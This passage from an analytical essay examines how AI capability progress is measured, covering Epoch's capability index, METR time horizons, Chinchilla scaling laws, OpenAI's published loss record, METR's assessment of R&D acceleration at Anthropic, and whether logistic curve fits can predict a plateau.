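| Epoch Capabilities Index | the same gain in log-odds on any given benchmark | assumes one shape of curve for every benchmark |
| Time horizon | the same number of extra minutes | human time may not track difficulty for AI |

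### The case against every y-axis

Each of these scales measures something definite, but Lewis doubts the inference from that measurement to capability. A person who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better. A rough relationship between scores and ability is enough to rank people, but comparing the sizes of the gaps between them requires an almost exact one.

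The index appears to solve this because its units are equal by construction. Lewis objects that this equality depends on σ, the function Epoch AI assumed to link capability to score. With a logistic link, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. If the link were a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the second rise would be only about 1.7 times the first. Ho and colleagues found that the two versions fit the data about equally well, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.864 and 0.868. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the overall picture would look much the same with either link.

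The choice of benchmarks worries Lewis more. People design and use tests that separate current models from each other and from those expected soon. If newer tests separate models more sharply than older ones, steady progress can look like acceleration. The fitted slopes should correct for this, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same logistic shape. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 were, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Many of the new tests also covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began releasing models that were good at them.

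Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best index score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR's time horizons accelerated similarly that year. Lewis suspects that both measures have the same flaw, because METR's set joins tasks of a few seconds to much longer ones, and the trend steepened as models moved from one group to the other. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a single benchmark with a low slope, which is what we would expect if Lewis is right. But one benchmark is weak evidence, and Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the data too. Ho and colleagues also report that their method for detecting accelerations gave false alarms in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration, which is another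 reason for caution.

Minutes are a ratio scale, but Lewis argues that the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A doctoral student might solve in an hour a problem that takes someone else weeks, and few people would describe that as a hundredfold difference in mathematical ability. If Lewis is right, exponential growth in time horizons may reflect steady growth in ability.

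A task's length also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. Multiplying every task's length by a constant factor would change every time horizon but not the doubling time.

### A scale can be useful without being true

The best reply to Lewis is that a scale need not match some true quantity of capability, as long as it predicts outcomes people care about. One commenter on the post compared this to engineering, where engineers list the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, build a model that links the two, and keep checking whether it works.

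The index does fairly well by this standard. Ho and colleagues found that it predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. Anthropic computes a similar index that includes the company's internal tests, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an R² above 0.99 for the same relationship. These figures show only that some tests predict other tests, and many of those tests involve similar coding work.

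*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used 93 model versions to estimate how strongly demand for AI models, an outcome that matters outside testing, rises with capability. The coefficient was 1.85 per standard deviation with the study's own capability measure and 2.05 with Epoch's index, a difference well within the margin of error. However, when Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

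Successful prediction also doesn't prove that the index's units are equal. A formula that predicts demand from the index can be rewritten to predict it just as well from the square of the index, by taking the square root first. The reply therefore supports using the index to forecast a specific outcome within the tested range, but not the claim that AI in general has started to improve twice as fast.

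### Unequal steps in METR's tasks

METR's data allow a partial test of whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's equation assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AI systems' successes and failures, and related difficulty to human time with a flexible rising curve.

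The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were, on average, hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones. Elsewhere, the curve was close to METR's straight line. Lengthening a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires a much smaller gain in log-odds than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The gain is measured in log-odds because this analysis also uses a logistic link.

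To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their two models to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted success on the rest. Both models did better than a straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures tested. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves were nearly the same. The reanalysis therefore changes the earlier part of the trend more than the recent estimates.

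Nguyen and Fithian's results also partly support METR's chart. Their estimates of the AI systems' underlying ability, once shifted and rescaled, matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). METR may have been measuring ability on its tasks better than it was measuring time. This fits Lewis's suggestion that exponential growth in minutes is close to steady growth in ability, at least when ability is measured in log-odds. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relation between time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than those METR now has.

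### What survives a change of scale

Rankings stay the same under any change of scale that preserves order. If one system is above another on the index, it is still above after squaring all the numbers or taking their logarithms. The order in which a developer's models cross two thresholds also stays the same, as does the date of each crossing. If risk rises with capability on one scale, it also does on the other, because the claim depends only on order.

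A different set of tests can still change the ranking. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models using its own collection of benchmarks, and its rank correlation with Epoch's index was 0.84, which is high but allows many differences in order. Some of these differences arise because models have specialised strengths. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software version.

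Whether progress is accelerating or slowing, and whether a system is "twice as capable" or "halfway to human level", depends on the scale used. Suppose the best AI system scores 140 on Epoch AI's index one year, 145 the next and 150 the year after. Epoch AI says that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when it launched the index, so the horizon might go from one hour to two and then four. Scores on some benchmark might go from 88% to 95% and then 98%. The same progress can correctly be described as steady on the index, accelerating in hours and slowing in benchmark score.

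The nonlinear-risk claim becomes testable when the forecaster divides a change in the chance of harm by something with an agreed unit. With invented numbers, it could take any of these forms:

- Per month: the monthly chance of a serious break-in at a given group of hospitals rises from 1.0% to 1.6% over six months, or 0.1 percentage points a month.
- Per dollar: an attacker who spends $100 on AI computing has a 2% chance of breaking in, and one who spends $1,000 has a 5% chance, so the extra $900 buys three percentage points.
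- Per point on a named test: the best score on a cybersecurity index rises by four points during the same six months, so the monthly chance of a break-in at the hospitals rises by 0.15 percentage points per index point.

Researchers already publish capability measurements in similar units. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the 80% time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on simulated attacks rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computing budget grew by a given factor, with no plateau in the range tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*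 combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a Cyber ECI, which could serve as the named test.

With separate evidence about the chance of harm, a forecaster who believes risk is steepening can predict that the next four points on the Cyber ECI will raise that chance by more than the 0.6 percentage points that the last four added. If they add less, the forecast was wrong, and relabelling the capability axis would not change that.

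## Do real gains in capability get more expensive?

Capability has no agreed unit, but developers can measure the resources used to produce it, counting computing power in operations, data in tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process and generate) and research in working days.

The argument that AI progress will truly slow, rather than just appear to slow on a saturated test, has three premises:

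1. Each further gain takes more computing power, data or research than the one before.
2. Developers cannot keep increasing these inputs as fast as they have so far.
3. No new method will make up the difference.

The argument needs all three claims to be true. There is good evidence that each gain requires more resources than the last when the method stays the same. It is much less clear that those resources are about to run short, and the results of 2026 suggest that researchers have not run out of better methods.

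### A formula for diminishing returns

The best-known evidence for rising costs comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted this formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.
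- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the irreducible loss, 1.69 in this fit.
- A, B, α and β are constants, with values of 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 2.30 if it is 10%. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a text.

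Some of the loss is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. No model could be sure which time follows "The train leaves at". The two fractions in the formula make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as developers enlarge the model and its training data.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test its findings, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Halving its reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters and 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as much data. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so it would need about 91 times as much. Each further halving multiplies the bill by 91 again:

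| Halvings | Parameters | Tokens | Computing power | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 540 billion | 17 trillion | 91 | 0.123 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 4.1 trillion | 198 trillion | 8,300 | 0.062 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 32 trillion | 2,350 trillion | 760,000 | 0.031 | 1.72 |

The factor of 91 is sensitive to the exponents, and would be just over 50 if both were 0.35. The formula describes one family of methods on one mix of text, and a better method can change the constants. The formula therefore supports the claim that gains get more expensive with a given method, but not the stronger claim that they get more expensive whatever researchers do.

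### Small falls in loss, large gains in ability

The first halving in the table takes 91 times as much computing power and lowers the total loss by only 6%. That figure may understate the gain in capability, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant.

Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 are routine and ten are decisions that must all be right. One model gives the right choice a 20% chance at each decision, and a better model gives it 80%. If they do equally well on the routine tokens, their average loss per token differs by only 0.014. But the chance of getting all ten decisions right rises from one in ten million to about one in nine.

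A model's loss can also fall in ways that help users very little, such as when the model gets better at guessing the names that programmers give to variables. The formula predicts the loss, so predicting useful ability from it requires separate evidence about how the two are related.

### How long inputs can keep growing

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. The 91-fold increase would take a little over three years at fourfold annual growth, and six and a half years at twofold.

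In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, also from 2024, Epoch AI identified electricity and chip manufacturing as the tightest physical limits. It concluded that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030 if a developer was willing to pay for it. The estimate, now two years old, implies that these limits allow nearly fourfold growth a year from 2023 to 2030, which is roughly the existing trend.

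Data could run short sooner. Epoch AI put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. The second halving in the table would use two-thirds of that stock, and the third would need almost eight times the whole stock. Developers can also train on images, text generated by other models, or problems whose answers a computer can check, so the shortage limits training on public human-written text more than it limits AI as a whole.

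The money to pay for these inputs has been growing faster. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Much of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, which raises the combined growth rate even if neither company grows faster than before.

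Growth like this cannot last long. If a group of companies with $100 billion in revenue kept growing eightfold a year, its revenue would exceed the world economy's annual output within four years. Growth in spending on computing power must also slow at some point. But these limits don't establish when, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown in the next year or two needs evidence of a particular shortage.

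### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a record of the loss of its own models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stood.

The record covers 13 models tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's own software. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, according to the same article. The typical (geometric mean) probability of giving the right token was 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the mathematics model.

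In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) and a third METR researcher fitted two connected straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under Hoffmann's formula, the yearly falls should instead get smaller if a developer's computing power grows by the same factor every year, because each year removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss.

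As a rough estimate of the change, suppose that the loss was 0.88 at the break, that 0.50 of this was irreducible, and that Hoffmann's exponents apply to OpenAI's code. Computing power alone would then have to grow 1.5-fold a year to produce the old pace and 31-fold a year to produce the new one. With an irreducible loss of 0.30, the figures are 1.3 and 8. The true irreducible loss is unknown, but under either assumption, fourfold yearly growth in computing power could not produce the new pace without better methods or a backlog of delayed progress.

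In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI had a backlog because it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research, along with computing power it had not yet been able to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If this is right, the sensible rate to extrapolate is the average over the whole period. From GPT-4 to the mathematics model, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or about 0.04 a year, which is about twice the pace before the break rather than seven times.

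The measurement may also be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. It also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, but considers this unlikely. Another concern it raises is that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. A line of code with a total loss of 8 has an average loss per token of 0.8 if it is split into ten tokens and 1.0 if it is split into eight. A switch to longer tokens in 2024 would have hidden some progress at the time and made the later break look sharper.

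OpenAI plotted the loss against dates, so even a perfect record could not show whether each gain now takes more computation. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI got more from each operation in 2026 or used many more operations.

The period when loss barely improved may be the most useful part of the record for judging the slowdown argument. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, even though the two had nearly the same loss. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes the difference almost entirely to reasoning and to post-training, the training that follows pretraining. When gains from pretraining stalled, OpenAI improved its models by these other means, and gains from pretraining later resumed.

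This may also explain why broader measures did not break from their trend in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note suggesting that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason before answering. Capability indices measure that skill, but the loss does not. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and says such notes get less review than its full reports.

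### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

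METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimates of the speed-up on it vary with the analysis:

| Estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
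| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was near 1.3 or 3. It gave two possible reasons why the result was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

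The cause of the speed-up matters more for the slowdown argument than its exact size. If Anthropic had sped up only by buying computing power faster, its progress would still depend on buying more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident this was not the cause. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

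Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take the claim most damaging to the slowdown argument on trust.

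There is less public evidence about the cause. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa's METR note *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) argues from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what each researcher could do.

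Some readers think the change was a single step. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic had no similar speedup until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic's speedup could be the same advance arriving later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup.

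A new kind of training can easily cause a temporary burst. Suppose a company's total computing power grows fourfold a year, and over two years the company raises the share it uses for reasoning training from 1% to 50%. Computing power for that training grows 800-fold over the two years, or about 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth has to fall back towards fourfold a year.

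Another possibility is that much of the speed-up came from Claude Mythos Preview, a larger kind of model than Anthropic had released before. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone fit a single jump with no change of pace afterwards, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this fit the data quite well. On this reading, progress still accelerated, but less than METR's central estimate suggests.

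The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress, defined as at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

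### Google DeepMind's steady trend

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. According to the news site Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

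Google obtained Argon's gain in capability by spending more. This fits the premise that progress is expensive, but Google could still afford the increase.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AI more of the credit. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports an interview in which he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality and rapid release of four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. The two accounts are compatible if AI's help mostly offset the rising cost of each gain. Progress could then stay on its old trend when it would have slowed without AI.

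### Higher costs and faster progress

Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. The calculation treats capability as the product of computing power and the efficiency of the methods that use it. If each used to contribute half of yearly growth, doubling that growth through better methods alone requires methods to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress on methods depends on the square root of labour, so tripling it requires nine times as much labour. Other plausible assumptions give a factor as low as four.

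Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, so this agreement only weakly supports Cotra's estimate.

An invented case shows how gains can become much more expensive while yearly progress speeds up. Suppose that each unit of capability takes twice as much research as the one before, starting at 100 researcher-years. The number of human researchers doubles every year, and from year 3 AI makes them faster:

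| Year | Human researchers | Speed-up from AI | Effective researcher-years | Cost of each unit gained | Units gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 3 | 400 | 3 | 1,200 | 400 and 800 | 2 |
| 4 | 800 | 6 | 4,800 | 1,600 and 3,200 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 12 | 19,200 | 6,400 and 12,800 | 2 |

In year 5, a unit of capability costs on average 96 times as much as in year 1, but capability rises twice as fast. Someone who looked only at the cost column would wrongly forecast a slowdown.

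The speed-up from AI has to double every year to keep progress at two units a year. If the speed-up had stayed at 3, the company would have gained 1.25 units in year 4 and 1.13 in year 5, with yearly gains continuing to fall toward one unit. A large but constant speed-up therefore accelerates progress only temporarily in this model. METR's estimate covers about a year of faster progress at one company, which is too short to show whether AI's contribution will keep growing fast enough to sustain that pace.

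Computing power could still limit progress, even if AI supplies most of the research labour. Some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would miss out on the extra gains that such methods bring at larger scales. Davidson expects this effect to be small, because AI companies probably remeasure their methods every few months at close to the scale they are using.

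## Can a coming plateau be read from a trend line?

Nobody knows when computing power, data or better methods will run short, so some forecasters look for signs of a plateau by fitting a curve to past capability measurements and checking whether it has begun to flatten. This rarely works when the limit is unknown, because a curve that will level off looks almost the same as one that won't until growth is close to slowing.

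### Why a logistic curve starts out looking exponential

The two curves have these formulas:

exponential: h = a·e^(kt)

logistic: h = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

- h is the quantity that grows, here the time horizon.
- t is time.
- k is the growth rate. The doubling time of the exponential is 0.693/k.
- a is the exponential's value at time zero.
- L is the limit that the logistic curve approaches.
- m is the date of the bend, or inflection point. The curve is steepest there, and h is exactly half of L.

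Long before the bend, e^(−k(t − m)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the logistic formula hardly matters. Without it, the formula becomes L·e^(k(t − m)), which is the exponential a·e^(kt) with a = L·e^(−km). Early measurements can therefore reveal k and a but not L, because a higher limit with a later bend can give the same a.

Suppose that a time horizon starts at one minute and at first doubles every seven months. The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves, all in minutes:

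| Seven-month periods | Exponential | Logistic, limit 1,000 | Logistic, limit 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 942 | 14,078 |

Two logistic curves whose limits differ by a factor of 100 are only 6% apart after six periods, or three and a half years. The lower curve bends around period 10, and even then the two differ by only a factor of two, which is about the usual error in a single METR estimate.

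Small errors in the data also become large errors in the estimated limit. In period 8, the lower curve is at 204 minutes. A forecaster who knew the starting value and growth rate exactly but measured 245 minutes, 20% too high, would infer a limit of about 5,500 minutes instead of 1,000. A measurement 26% too high would lie above the exponential, so the forecaster would infer no limit. Errors this large are plausible. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in task lengths could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, and it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

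### The dispute over METR's trend

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month. An exponential fitted their data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date). METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated limit when only the early part of the curve is fitted.

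In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that had each been the best of their time. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before they published the paper. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but theirs had an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues still considered continued exponential growth plausible, but wanted to show that forecasts of it were fragile.

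They also proposed a model in which two technologies multiply each other:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

- b is base ability, which comes from pretraining and ordinary post-training.
- r is reasoning ability, which comes from training a model to reason at length before it answers. It is zero for models without that training.
- γ₁ and γ₂ are constants.

If base ability alone gives a horizon of 20 minutes and reasoning multiplies it by five, the horizon is 100 minutes. Doubling base ability then adds 100 minutes rather than 20. In the main version of this model, base ability and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time. In the fitted model, the curve for base ability bends on November 21, 2024, just after the first reasoning model came out, and the curve for reasoning ability bends on June 6, 2026. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then levelled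 off.

The paper compares five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured horizons. The square root gives a rough typical miss in minutes:

| Curve | What the fit tried to get right | Mean squared error | Square root (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5.2 |
| Base and reasoning, logistic | success on individual tasks | 203.69 | 14.3 |
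| METR's exponential | logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18.4 |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | success on individual tasks | 511.80 | 22.6 |
| Base and reasoning, exponential | success on individual tasks | 2,874.67 | 53.6 |

The single logistic curve looks far better than the rest, but it is the only one that Ge and colleagues fitted to minimise the error in the table, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. Under METR's method, predicting half the true value is an equally large error for GPT-3, with a horizon of nine seconds, and for GPT-5, with 138 minutes in this dataset. The table uses squared minutes, so the GPT-5 error counts about 850,000 times as much. The table therefore mostly measures how well each curve matches the latest few models.

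The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. The model with two exponentials can reproduce METR's curve if the contribution of reasoning is set close to zero, so the curve's shape can't explain why the model's error is more than eight times as large as METR's. All five curves were also judged against data used to fit them, and most had more adjustable parameters than METR's two, which makes it easier to match past data without predicting the future any better.

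The paper's theorem is about a product of several logistic curves whose bends come at equal intervals. The product grows exponentially before the first bend. Between the first and last bends it keeps growing, but more slowly each time a curve levels off. After the last bend it can at most quadruple. For example, if three curves each grow by 10% a month at first, their product grows by about 33% a month, then 21%, then 10%, and finally hardly at all.

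Growth in such a product can only slow down, but METR's trend had sped up. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Growth in the model that Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up, because the factor 1 + γ₂·r stays at 1 until reasoning arrives and then rises. A further technology could cause another acceleration in the same way, so the theorem implies a plateau only if the list of technologies is complete.

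### Testing the forecast

A logistic curve is at half its limit when it bends, so doubling the horizon at the bend gives the limit. In the dataset that Ge and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The horizon at the bend in June was therefore about 100 minutes, which implies a limit of about 200 minutes.

| Model | Horizon (minutes) | Tasks | Multiple of the implied limit |
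|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 173 | old set | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 | old set | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 719 | enlarged set | 3.6 |
| Best public models, November 2026 | 1,620 | new, harder tasks | 8.1 |

METR had published its estimate for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the paper appeared. The estimate was above the implied limit, but its 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it was weak evidence against the curve.

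Opus 4.6 was a stronger test, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. On the enlarged task set, METR's estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5, 29% for o3 and 11% for Opus 4.5. Raising the implied limit by 55%, the largest of these increases, gives about 310 minutes. The bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 318 minutes (5.3 hours), so the model was slightly above the limit even on this cautious comparison. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, about two weeks after the paper's date.

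Errors in human working times are unlikely to explain the gap between the curve's implied limit and the later horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such an error would move the limit and the later horizons together, so the ratio between them would stay about the same. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

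The single logistic curve also fits older models poorly. If it had an inflection point in June 2025 and a limit of 200 minutes, and passed through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would give GPT-4 a horizon of a few seconds, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes. An error of about five minutes adds little to the mean squared error, so minimizing that error could still produce such a curve.

The model that combines base and reasoning ability has to be tested on later data, because it predicted no plateau before mid-2026. In that model, reasoning ability reaches half its limit in June 2026. If base ability had almost levelled off by then, the time horizon could at most roughly double afterwards. If the horizon doubles every seven months from o3's 94 minutes, it reaches about six hours in June 2026, which would put the limit at roughly 12 hours.

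In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is more than twice the rough 12-hour limit, but the change of tasks makes the comparison loose and makes it risky to put old and new estimates on one trend line. A rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 27 hours in November would suggest a doubling time of seven or eight months, but the 12-hour estimate came from a nearly saturated set of tasks and had an interval reaching 66 hours.

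Epoch AI's index offers a check independent of METR's tasks. GPT-5 is set at 150 on that scale, and Lee reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so a rise of 16 points is hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in 2025.

### What continued growth leaves open

These results refute a limit near 200 minutes, but not the broader argument that each method eventually levels off. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's exponential as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to sustain it. Breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but a trend line does not guarantee that they will continue.

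In the model, base ability starts to level off in late 2024, but OpenAI's loss record shows that its pretraining began to improve much faster in early 2026. Either base ability had not levelled off as modelled, or new methods made it start improving again. The second explanation would fit the paper's argument but not its forecast.

The argument is hard to test because almost any continued growth can be attributed to a breakthrough. A forecaster could make it testable by deciding in advance what counts as a breakthrough. For example, they could predict that the doubling time will rise above 12 months if no leading company introduces a new type of training by the end of 2027. Growth at the old pace without a new type of training would then be evidence against the argument.

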